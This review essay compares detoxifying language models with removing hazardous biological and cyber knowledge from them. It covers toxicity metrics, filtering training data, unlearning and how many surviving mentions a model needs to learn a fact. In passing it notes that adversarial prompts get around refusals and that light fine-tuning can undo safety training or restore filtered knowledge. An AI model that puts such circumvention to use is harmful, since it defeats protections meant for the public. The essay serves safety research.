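# Removing toxicity and removing hazardous knowledge from language models: where the comparison holds and where it fails

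## What detoxification does, and what removing hazardous knowledge would require

Detoxification means making a language model produce less rude, hateful or abusive text. By 2020 researchers had noticed that models trained on web pages would produce insults and slurs even after a harmless prompt. They usually labeled the offensive text, removed it or steered the model away from it, and tested the result. A few years later, other researchers applied much the same steps to technical knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The two problems appear similar, but detoxification experiments are simpler and their numerical results are easier to interpret.

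### Pretraining, fine-tuning and sampling

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model learns regularities in the text, including tone. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of texts or examples chosen for a particular purpose.

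A program generates text from the finished model by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Two runs from the same prompt (the user's opening text) will therefore usually differ. A model that behaved well once may behave badly the next time, so measuring its behaviour requires many samples.

### How researchers score toxicity

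Nobody can grade millions of samples by hand, so researchers used a classifier, a program that scores text automatically. The standard choice was Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It scores a short text between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used the tool to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

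In practice, "toxic" came to mean "scores at least 0.5 on Perspective", but that score is less reliable than it looks. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found several problems. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let the people who labelled the training comments mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone. Jigsaw also normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70 percent of readers would object. And it retrained the classifier from time to time without letting users call the older version.

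Perspective will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets so that a fixed baseline remains available.

### A detoxification run on GPT-2

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues set the pattern for much of this work with *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which measured how often a model produces toxic text when it continues ordinary web text. They took sentences from OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt, which gave them 99,016 prompts (rounded to 100,000 in the literature).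 Of these, 21,744 were toxic and 77,272 were not. The mix is far more toxic than the web at large, since only about 2 percent of the documents in OpenWebText score as toxic.

For each prompt they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and scored every one. Two figures summarise the result.

- Expected maximum toxicity: take the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, then average those maxima over all prompts.
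- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.1 and one scores 0.8. Their mean is about 0.13, but the prompt counts as 0.8 in the first figure and as 1 in the second. Both figures measure the worst of 25 continuations, so they are much higher than the toxicity of a typical one.

The main model in the experiment was GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. On toxic prompts, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 and its toxicity probability was 0.88. On non-toxic prompts, the figures were 0.51 and 0.48, so about half of those prompts led to at least one toxic continuation among 25.

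To detoxify GPT-2, Gehman and colleagues continued its pretraining for three passes over the 2 percent of OpenWebText documents with the lowest toxicity scores. This set contained about 150,000 documents, none of which had supplied the prompts. The toxicity probability fell from 0.48 to 0.23 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic prompts. As a check, they ran the same procedure on the most toxic 2 percent, and the probability on non-toxic prompts rose to 0.77, so ordinary further training could move the tendency in either direction. A cruder method, which stopped the model from producing any word on a list of profanities and slurs, only lowered the probability on toxic prompts from 0.88 to 0.81.

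They also checked whether the treatment had damaged the model by measuring perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 18 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. On web text outside the training set, GPT-2's perplexity rose only slightly, from 18.04 before the treatment to 18.57 after it.

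The method took little compute and reduced toxic output, but did not eliminate it. For 327 of the prompts, every model in the study, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues asked whether a model can ever fully "forget" toxic training data through further training. Their experiment could not answer this because it measured what the models tended to produce, not what they retained.

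Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, repeated the treatment on 1,225 especially difficult prompts from the same collection. Untreated GPT-2 produced toxic text on 38.9 percent of them. Continued pretraining on the cleanest 2 percent of the corpus reduced this to 16.5 percent, and on the cleanest 5 percent to 11.2 percent. They then trained a second copy of GPT-2 on text the classifier had flagged as toxic, and lowered the probability of any token to which this copy gave a higher probability than the detoxified model did. This reduced the rate to 5.75 percent.

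### Working through the later comparison

*DeStein* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compares several detoxification methods on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. It uses 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts, rescored before the comparison with a newer version of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues cite an earlier rescoring of the whole prompt collection that cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49 percent, so figures from 2020 and 2024 are not directly comparable.

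One of the methods in the comparison, DExperts, works quite differently from continued pretraining. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned two further copies of GPT-2 on comments that people had rated for toxicity: an "expert" on about 1.4 million inoffensive comments and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 toxic ones. At each step the original model gives every candidate token a raw score z, the expert gives it z⁺ and the anti-expert z⁻. The program then uses

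z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

in place of z, with α = 2, and converts the result into probabilities. A token that the anti-expert likes much better than the expert becomes improbable. GPT-2's own parameters stay exactly as they were.

| Method on GPT-2-large | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.557 | 0.567 | 27.3 |
| Continued pretraining on non-toxic text | 0.378 | 0.261 | 46.9 |
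| DExperts | 0.270 | 0.089 | 74.4 |
| DeStein | 0.203 | 0.061 | 37.8 |

The last row shows the method that Li, Jiang and colleagues proposed, which shifts the model's internal activations during sampling. They also ran the comparison, so they had an interest in its outcome, though the fall in toxicity for the two older methods agrees with what others had found.

The toxicity probabilities are easier to grasp as rates per continuation. If every continuation had the same chance q of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 draws would be 1 − (1 − q)²⁵. For the untreated model that chance is 0.567, so q is about 3.3 percent. Continued pretraining lowers q to about 1.2 percent, and DExperts lowers it to about 0.4 percent. The true averages are somewhat higher because some prompts are more provocative than others, but the scale is right. Even untreated GPT-2-large produced non-toxic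 text most of the time, and DExperts made toxic continuations roughly nine times rarer.

The perplexity column measures something different from the 18.04 and 18.57 of the earlier experiment. Those figures measured how well the treated model predicted text that people had written. Here, a larger GPT-2 model scores the treated model's own output, and a high value means that the larger model gives that output a low probability. Part of the rise from 27 to 47 and then to 74 may not reflect a loss of fluency, because a polite continuation of an abusive sentence is unexpected. Li, Jiang and colleagues say that some increase after toxic prompts is reasonable. But perplexity also rose after harmless prompts, from 25 to 43 with continued pretraining and to 67 with DExperts, and they count that as a defect.

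Liu and colleagues had reported a much smaller rise in perplexity. On non-toxic prompts only, it went from 25 to 31 with continued pretraining and to 32 with DExperts. The untreated model scores about 25 in both papers, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain why DExperts scores 32 in one and 67 in the other. The cause is probably some other difference in set-up. Human raters in the 2021 study judged the DExperts output as fluent as plain GPT-2's. The drop in toxicity holds up across the two papers, but the resulting perplexity is uncertain by a factor of about two.

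These experiments tested GPT-2, a 2019 model, and graded its output in 2020 with a version of Perspective that is no longer available. From January 2027, nobody will be able to run the same test with any version. The experiments still matter because they established a way of thinking about removal, in which a program can recognise bad text and success means a lower score.

### What removing hazardous knowledge aims at

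Hazardous knowledge is precise technical information that would help someone cause serious harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test for such knowledge and a method for removing it. The paper sorts the material by degree of danger. Textbook biology, which a model should keep, is at the safe end, and instructions for a weapon are at the dangerous end. Between them is expert material such as reverse genetics, the protocols for reconstructing viruses. Li, Pan and colleagues try to remove this middle band because they expect the worst capabilities to depend on it.

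They worry about users with bad intentions, often ones without much skill. An AI coding assistant might let a novice carry out a cyberattack that used to require training. A biology assistant might help someone solve a problem that would otherwise have stalled a weapons project. Within biology, they worry most about agents that spread from person to person and could start a pandemic.

In the detoxification work, by contrast, the user was the potential victim. Liu and colleagues chose non-toxic prompts because they were concerned about someone who "might unexpectedly receive harmful output". An average over ordinary prompts is a good measure of that risk, since a ninefold drop in the rate of insults means about a ninefold drop in the number of people who get one. But a malicious user chooses the prompt and tries again when it fails. At the DExperts rate of 0.4 percent per continuation, a person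 who drew 1,000 continuations would have about a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one toxic one. Laboratory protocols differ from insults in that a novice who sampled 1,000 of them might not be able to tell which was correct. Even so, a failure rate low enough for a comment section gives little protection against a malicious user seeking hazardous knowledge.

The old sequence looked reusable partly because the alternative was weak. Developers' main safeguard was to train models to refuse harmful requests, and Li, Pan and colleagues point out that adversarial prompts can get around a refusal. If the knowledge is gone, a user who gets past the refusal gains nothing. The tools also already existed. For filtering hazardous material out of training data, Li, Pan and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Ngo and colleagues at the company Cohere, which Hartmann and colleagues list among pipelines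 for filtering out toxicity. Gehman and colleagues had already used the word "unlearning" about toxicity. It means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned something. The test also took the same form, which was to lower one automatic score while holding others, for general ability, steady.

Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledged some of the difficulties. Users who can fine-tune a filtered model may restore the hazardous knowledge. Much of that knowledge also has legitimate uses, so they suggest that developers offer the filtered model to the public and the full one to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. Detoxification has no obvious counterpart to this arrangement.

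### The steps at which the analogy can hold or fail

Removing a hazardous capability involves seven tasks, and succeeding at one of them with toxicity does not guarantee success at the next.

1. Classify the target. It may be a manner of speaking, which a model can drop while it keeps what it knows, or it may be a body of knowledge. The people who detoxified GPT-2 never had to ask.
2. Find it in the training text. Perspective reduced this to one score per document. A technical subject needs a different kind of detector.
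3. Filter it out before pretraining. OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive Reddit communities when it assembled GPT-2's training text, yet about 4 percent of the documents still scored as toxic, and the detoxification run started from the finished model.
4. Suppress it in a model that has already been through training, as continued pretraining and DExperts both try to do.
5. Check what the model can still work out from the facts that remain, or from facts that the user supplies. Nothing in the GPT-2 experiments corresponds to this.
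6. Measure the result, and decide whether the test should imitate an ordinary user or a determined one.
7. Count the losses. With GPT-2 these were a matter of fluency. With virology or computer security they would fall on people who need the same knowledge for their work, including those who defend against attacks.

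## Deciding whether the target is a manner of speaking or a body of knowledge

A developer must first decide whether the target is a manner of speaking or a body of knowledge. A manner of speaking, such as rudeness, can change while the information stays the same. The developer can usually decide by asking three questions.

1. Could someone rewrite the harmful text harmlessly and keep all its information?
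2. Does a model need precise information to produce it?
3. Does the harm happen when a person reads the text, or only when someone acts on it?

The answers for an insult in a comment thread are yes, no, and "on reading". The answers for a protocol to reconstruct a virus are no, yes, and "on acting". When the answers fit neither pattern, the target usually has several parts that need separate treatment.

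### Whether a harmless rewrite exists

Researchers in text detoxification have asked people the rewriting question thousands of times. They take an existing rude sentence and try to make it polite while keeping its content, which they treat as a form of style transfer. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of its 15-language competition as a change of register.

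To build a training set for this task, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, took 21,000 toxic English sentences from Reddit, Twitter and a comment collection released by Jigsaw, and asked three crowd workers to rewrite each one. Other workers then checked that the new version kept the meaning and was not offensive. In one mild example, "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty", a worker changed "idiots" to "people", which removed the insult but kept the political claim. On average, the workers changed a sentence in only 1.36 places.

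Logacheva and colleagues measured preserved content automatically with a cosine similarity. A program turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If the original has embedding a and the rewrite has embedding b, the measure is

(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. An exact copy therefore scores 1. The workers' own rewrites averaged 0.77, while simply deleting the swear words scored 0.93.

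That ranking is misleading. In one comment, the only word describing the economies of Venezuela and Iraq was an obscenity, so deleting it left no claim at all. Human assessors judged a sample of 200 sentences and found that deletion had preserved the meaning in 44.5 percent of them. For a model that Logacheva and colleagues had trained on the workers' rewrites, the figure was 92.5 percent. (That model replaced the obscenity with "bad".)

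Dementieva and colleagues later changed the measure so that it also compares the machine's rewrite with a human one. With s for the original sentence, g for the machine's version and r for the human version, it is

w₁ cos(s, g) + w₂ cos(g, r), where w₁ + w₂ = 1.

A program that merely copies the original no longer gets full marks.

Workers produced acceptable rewrites for 12,610 of the 21,000 English sentences, or 60 percent. Of the rest, some were not offensive in the first place, some made no sense, and some had rewrites that failed the checks. Others were offensive because of their content, such as "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives", and could not be made polite without changing their meaning.

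The share of toxic text that someone can rewrite depends heavily on its source. For the Japanese part of the 2025 competition, an annotator rewrote 600 of 3,488 sentences from an anonymous forum. Most of the others were toxic from beginning to end. The French team first had a language model screen out sentences that it judged impossible to detoxify. It rejected about half of those that scored 75 or more out of 100 for toxicity on Perspective, but only 22 percent of those between 50 and 75. A second language model found a loss of content in only 3.3 percent of the 600 French rewrites. Style transfer therefore worked very well on these sentences, but they had been chosen because a rewrite seemed possible.

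The question is easier to answer for a weapons protocol. A polite version, a translation or a summary is as dangerous as the original unless it leaves out the steps, in which case it no longer contains the hazardous information.

### Whether the text depends on precise information

A model can be abusive with a small vocabulary and no facts, because almost any insult will do. A laboratory protocol, however, may not work if one concentration is wrong. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) hypothesises that this difference helps explain why filtering training data has had different results for hazardous knowledge and toxicity. Its models were trained without text about dual-use biology, and they remained largely ignorant of the subject even after considerable further training on it. Two other groups had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and some of their models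 were easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts than unfiltered ones. Those groups suggested that a model sometimes has to understand bad behaviour to resist it.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that this explanation applies only to propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way that "do not require precise knowledge to be exhibited". Their examples are toxicity, attempted compliance with harmful requests, and alignment with a particular set of principles. They expect filtering to work for precise scientific or engineering facts that a model can learn only from a small subset of its training documents.

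They say their hypothesis is speculative. They framed it after seeing the results it is supposed to explain, and those results come from different models, filters and attacks. A cleaner test would remove toxicity from one copy of the training data and a technical subject from another, train a model on each, and attack both models in the same way.

The hypothesis also combines two conditions, precision and rarity, and one can hold without the other. Precision means a rough answer is useless. Rarity means a developer can delete the relevant documents and leave the model with little to learn from. The boiling point of water is precise, but it appears in so many places that no filter could remove it without removing much else. An obscure conspiracy theory is rare but not precise. Someone using the hypothesis to plan a removal should therefore check both conditions.

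### When the harm happens

An insult hurts the person who reads it, and its accuracy hardly matters. A protocol causes harm only if its steps are correct and someone obtains the materials and follows the steps without error. A fluent protocol that does not work may therefore give an attacker nothing, however alarming it looks, but a classifier that scores how dangerous a text sounds will treat it the same as one that works.

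Hazardous knowledge causes harm only when someone later acts on it, which is also why it has legitimate users. The same page can help both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker.

### Evidence that models learn style and knowledge separately

The three questions can be used to classify texts, but a developer has to change a model, so the distinction is useful only if style and knowledge can also be separated in the model. Researchers have looked at this mostly by adding a good style, which is easier to study than removing a bad one.

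Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which examined attempts to copy ChatGPT cheaply. They fine-tuned smaller models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated roughly 70 percent of the imitations as equal to ChatGPT's answers or better. On automatic tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the same models did no better than before the fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, and the raters missed the errors in their answers.

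The one exception came when Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions about facts in Wikipedia. The model's accuracy on such questions rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. Fine-tuning can therefore improve factual answers if the examples target them. Broad imitation data mainly transferred style because it contained too few examples on any particular subject.

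In the same year, other researchers proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format and style to use with users. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 both as a plain pretrained version and as a chat version with further training. At each step, the network's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and the final layer multiplies h by a matrix W to give every possible next token a score. Chen and colleagues froze all the earlier layers of the plain version, including the parts that relate one word to another, and adjusted only W until the model's token probabilities came as close as possible to those of the chat version.

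The table gives their results for the 13-billion-parameter model. ToxiGen contains prompts that tend to draw out hateful statements, AdvBench contains harmful questions, GSM contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether answers are factually correct. Lower scores are better on ToxiGen and AdvBench, and higher scores are better on the other two.

| Version of Llama 2 13B | ToxiGen toxicity score | AdvBench harm score | GSM, correct | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
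|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pretrained model | 0.85 | 4.34 | 6.6% | 23% |
| Same model with a few example answers in the prompt | 0.00 | 1.23 | 17.7% | 50% |
| Same model with a new final layer | 0.00 | 1.00 | 22.6% | 55% |
| Chat model | 0.00 | 1.00 | 32.4% | 71% |

Changing the last layer brought toxicity and harmful answers down to the chat model's level but closed only part of the gap in mathematics. A word problem about a bakery bill shows why. With the new last layer, the model set out its work step by step as the chat model does, but it added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Mathematics still improved somewhat because working step by step helps the model reach correct answers, so style and ability are not perfectly separate.

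*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports a similar split in ordinary fine-tuning. About 100 examples were enough to correct a model's style and format errors on mathematics and multi-step questions. A quick reader might have thought the model had learned the task, but its answers were still wrong. Reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. This counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, because it means that later training can improve ability as well as format.

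Part of the dispute comes from vague terms, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it has access to θ.

If the shortest program that makes a model perform well on a task is small, the model already contains most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute that shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. A search for such programs on mathematics, translation and instruction following, using models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, found that 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. The pretrained models could also perform well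 before any further training, but getting the most out of them typically took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After further training, far shorter programs achieved the same performance.

They did not test toxicity or hazardous knowledge, but the definition sharpens the question about precise information. A short program can switch on a tone, or an ability that is already in the parameters. If the model has never learned a set of facts and cannot work them out, the program must contain them, and its length grows with the number of facts. By the same reasoning, a short program could also reverse a change that affects only a model's manner. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples compromised a model's safety training.

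### Five hard cases

Insults and virus protocols are easy to classify. The targets in the next table are harder because their answers do not line up.

| Target | Harmless rewrite with the same information? | Precise information needed? | When the harm happens | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful claim in polite prose | No | No | Mostly on reading | Propensity, but not a register |
| Stereotype that works as a belief | No | No | Often on acting | Propensity that affects judgements |
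| Compliance with harmful requests | Depends on the request | Only to succeed | Usually on acting | Propensity that gives access to knowledge |
| Practical laboratory skill | No | Yes, and some of it is unwritten | On acting | Capability, partly outside the text |
| Finding software flaws | No | Some | On acting | Capability built on general skill |

Polite prose can make hateful claims, so "toxicity" covers more than tone. ToxiGen, which Hartvigsen and colleagues published in 2022, collects machine-written statements about minority groups, and most of the hateful ones contain no slurs or swearing. Changing their tone does not help because the harm is in the claim. Style-transfer research has largely avoided such text. The Italian team in the 2025 competition noted that labels for hate and for toxicity do not fully overlap, then used Perspective scores to choose which tweets to rewrite. The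 Hebrew team kept only explicitly offensive comments. Success on these datasets is therefore weak evidence about implicit hatred.

Still, a model needs no precise information to say that some group is lazy, so making that claim counts as a propensity. The ToxiGen column above supports this, since a new final layer brought the score to zero. However, a model can score zero by declining to continue, and the score doesn't measure whether it would use the same idea elsewhere.

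That possibility makes stereotypes difficult. A model might never state that women make poor engineers and yet rank job applications as though it were true. The harm then comes from a decision, as it does with hazardous knowledge, but the content is vague and appears all over the web, so filtering should work badly by the criteria of O'Brien and colleagues. A model also has to know that people hold a stereotype in order to recognise one, so deleting every mention could make it worse at avoiding the stereotype. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a model's values emerge from its broad knowledge and that targeted removal cannot reliably change them, though it presents this as an argument, not an experimental result.

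The closest measurement may be TruthfulQA, which includes many questions that people commonly answer with popular misconceptions. Changing only the final layer recovered two thirds of the 13-billion-parameter model's improvement on this benchmark and nearly all of the 7-billion-parameter model's. Apparently, much of what a model asserts about the world can change while the earlier layers stay the same. But a popular misconception about history, for example, may behave differently from a prejudice that shapes a ranking, so the comparison is limited evidence.

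Compliance with harmful requests requires both a willingness to try and the ability to give a correct answer, which depends on what the model knows. O'Brien and colleagues write "attempted compliance" because a model can agree to help and then produce nonsense. The AdvBench results suggest that willingness belongs with toxicity, since a new final layer was enough to stop the harmful answers. Training a model to refuse addresses its willingness but leaves the ability in place. Filtering biology out of the training data limits what the model can do in that field, but it may still agree to help with other crimes. For some requests, such as writing a threatening letter, compliance depends almost entirely on willingness because the task requires little special knowledge.

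Practical laboratory skill depends on precise information, but not all of it is written down. Workers learn from experience how a healthy cell culture looks, or which step to suspect when an experiment fails. A filter cannot remove this unwritten information and a model cannot have read it, though the model may still infer a likely cause when a user describes what went wrong. The biology questions in the WMDP benchmark cover laboratory techniques in multiple-choice form. A correct answer shows that a model knows something about a technique, but only trials with people in laboratories can establish whether a person using the model could carry out the technique.

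Finding software flaws fits the two-way split worst of all. A catalogue of known vulnerabilities is ordinary knowledge, precise and concentrated in a limited number of documents. But finding a new flaw requires understanding what a program does and where its author made a mistake, which a model can learn from any large collection of code. Barez and colleagues warn that even after a developer has successfully removed cybersecurity knowledge, a model may rebuild the capability by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept. They do not demonstrate this with an experiment, but the mathematics results point the same way. Adding a new final layer did not fully produce reasoning ability, and training on 100 examples did not produce it either, so reasoning behaves unlike a style. It is also not concentrated in a small set of documents, so there is nothing obvious to filter out. A developer could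 remove every published description of a software vulnerability and still have a model that understands code well enough to find new ones.

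## Finding the target in the training text

To keep a model from learning a subject, a developer has to find the training text that covers it. No detector finds all of that text, and if one misses 5 percent, the model can still learn one fact well and another not at all.

### What a detector has to recognise

Most people can recognize an abusive sentence without context, often from a single word. Labeling such sentences for a classifier takes no special training.

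A hazardous fact usually looks like any other technical fact, and only a specialist could judge whether it would help an attacker. That also depends on what else the attacker has, since a detail that is harmless alone can complete a dangerous procedure. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier partly on documents that experts had labelled. Single words are a poor guide because their meaning depends on context. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of "virus", which may belong to virology or to computer security.

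A general classifier for harmful text does not solve this problem. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes an audit of one that had scored a large web corpus. Of 975 documents the classifier rated severe, a second round of annotation confirmed 2.7 percent and found 61 percent benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, search-engine spam, source code and safety data sheets. A safety data sheet tells workers how to handle a dangerous chemical safely, so it shares much of its vocabulary with hazardous text. The audit covered only documents the classifier had flagged, so the number of harmful documents the classifier missed is unknown.

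The target may also be a small part of a document about something else. Rathi and Radford counted medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. About 23 percent of the documents contained none, and 37 percent were more than one-tenth medical. In the remaining 40 percent or so, medical tokens made up no more than a tenth of the text, perhaps a clause about food poisoning in an article on farming. A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents must either discard the whole article or keep the medical clause. On pages that their own document classifier flagged as medical, only half of the tokens were medical.

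A model can learn from these fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French even though its training documents were in English, with an occasional French phrase quoted inside them.

### Single facts, bodies of facts and the ability to use them

"Hazardous knowledge" can mean a single fact (one concentration in a protocol), a body of facts (virology) or the ability to use facts (working out why an experiment failed). O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of the training documents. There is also evidence that a model can learn much of a skill from text that never teaches it directly, in which case the sources of a hazardous capability would be spread widely over the corpus. Separating the three meanings mostly resolves the apparent conflict between these claims.

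Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents behind a model's answers. The direct method would be to delete one document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. They estimated the result with an influence function instead. For a document x and a model with parameters θ, it is

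influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

where f is the log-probability of the answer, L is the model's loss (its prediction error) on the document, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. ∇L describes how the document pushes on the parameters, and ∇f describes how the answer responds when the parameters move. H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the overall training loss changes in each direction. A large positive value means that the document made the answer more likely.

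They applied this to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million documents for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01 percent, to see whether any contained the answer.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 documents |
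|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure (one asked when a particular library at Yale opened), which probably explains its lower figure. The answer to each factual question depended on a mostly different set of documents. For the mathematics questions, a document that helped with one tended to help with others of the same type. Many of the influential documents showed how to carry out the procedure, for example with a few lines of JavaScript that calculate the slope of a line.

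The claim that the target sits in a small subset of the training text therefore holds fairly well for a single fact. A body of facts draws on many such subsets, so its spread depends on how specialised it is. Medicine appears in some form in three-quarters of FineWeb-Edu, but a method used by a few dozen virologists may appear in only a few dozen papers. The ability to use facts is spread widely, because models learn it from any text that demonstrates similar reasoning, including text about unrelated subjects.

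The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, and Ruis and colleagues concede that the documents that mattered most for the mathematics might lie outside it. They think this unlikely, because the sample did contain answers to many of the intermediate steps, and the documents with those answers had little influence. The mathematics was also very simple (two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations), so extending the result to laboratory work is a guess. Unexpectedly, in the larger model, the top few documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on mathematical questions than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may need to appear many times in training before a model memorizes it.

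The influential documents often gave the factual answer in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese, so an English keyword list would have missed them. This is a smaller observation, but it may be the most useful one for someone building a filter.

### Counting the mentions that a filter misses

If a model needs to see a fact many times to learn it, the number of mentions that survive a filter matters more than the percentage. Suppose a filter catches the same share of the mentions of every fact.

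| Mentions before filtering | Left if the filter catches 95% | Left if it catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (a common fact) | 100 | 20 |
| 200 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 (a rare fact) | 1 | 0.2 |

These are averages. If the filter's errors were independent, there would be a 36 percent chance that it removed every mention of the rare fact (0.95²⁰) and a 26 percent chance that two or more remained. To leave only one mention of the common fact on average, the filter would have to catch 99.95 percent of its mentions.

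In practice, filtering mistakes come in clusters. The corpus in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* repeats its better documents two to seven times, and the classifier's score for a document applies to every copy, so one mistake could leave seven mentions. Similarly, a filter that cannot process Portuguese misses every Portuguese mention.

Experiments with invented facts suggest how much a model would learn from 100 mentions of a fact, or from one. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted such facts at different rates into the training text of models with 360 million parameters, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper also cites Allen-Zhu and Li, who found near-perfect memorisation after 1,000 exposures in highly regular artificial text. The common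 fact, with 100 mentions left, falls within the range where accuracy was rising quickly, so the model may well have learned it, while the rare fact is at the very start of that range.

Studies of ordinary web text show the same trend, but less precisely. Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models of up to 176 billion parameters answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and the relationship was causal. Learning appears much slower in studies of this kind than in those using invented facts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests a likely reason: a document can name the right people or places without stating the fact, so the counts are too high. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition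 in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency also strongly predicts recall in languages other than English.

None of this shows how many mentions a developer can safely leave in the training text. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no clear point at which a model has "learned" a fact, and instead measures how recall changes with the number of times the model encounters it. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training and found that it learned 8 percent of the facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times and forgot 5.2 percent of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. A developer who leaves one mention of each of 1,000 rare facts should expect the model to remember some of them.

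The variety of the mentions also matters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught facts to two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, either by repeating one statement or by giving varied examples. On questions that required applying a fact or combining it with another, the models often gave roughly the right answer after repetition, but they were exactly right less often than after varied examples. A hundred leftover mentions in a hundred different papers are therefore probably worse than a hundred copies of one page.

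### What a leftover share does to a skill, and to toxicity

A skill does not fade in the same way when its examples are removed. Marosi and Antal (2026) measured this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, using models trained to predict moves from records of chess games. When a player's king is in check, the rules allow only moves that end the check. Marosi and Antal switched off the training signal at only those positions, about 7 percent of the total, so the models were never trained on the required replies.

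A model with 64 million parameters trained this way put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. Among the legal replies, the one it rated most probable was the move the player had actually made in 64 percent of positions, compared with 68 percent for a fully trained model and 30 percent for chance. The model had learned to recognise good moves from the rest of the games and lacked only the rule about answering check. Results were similar when Marosi and Antal deleted every game that contained a check, which is closer to what a document filter does.

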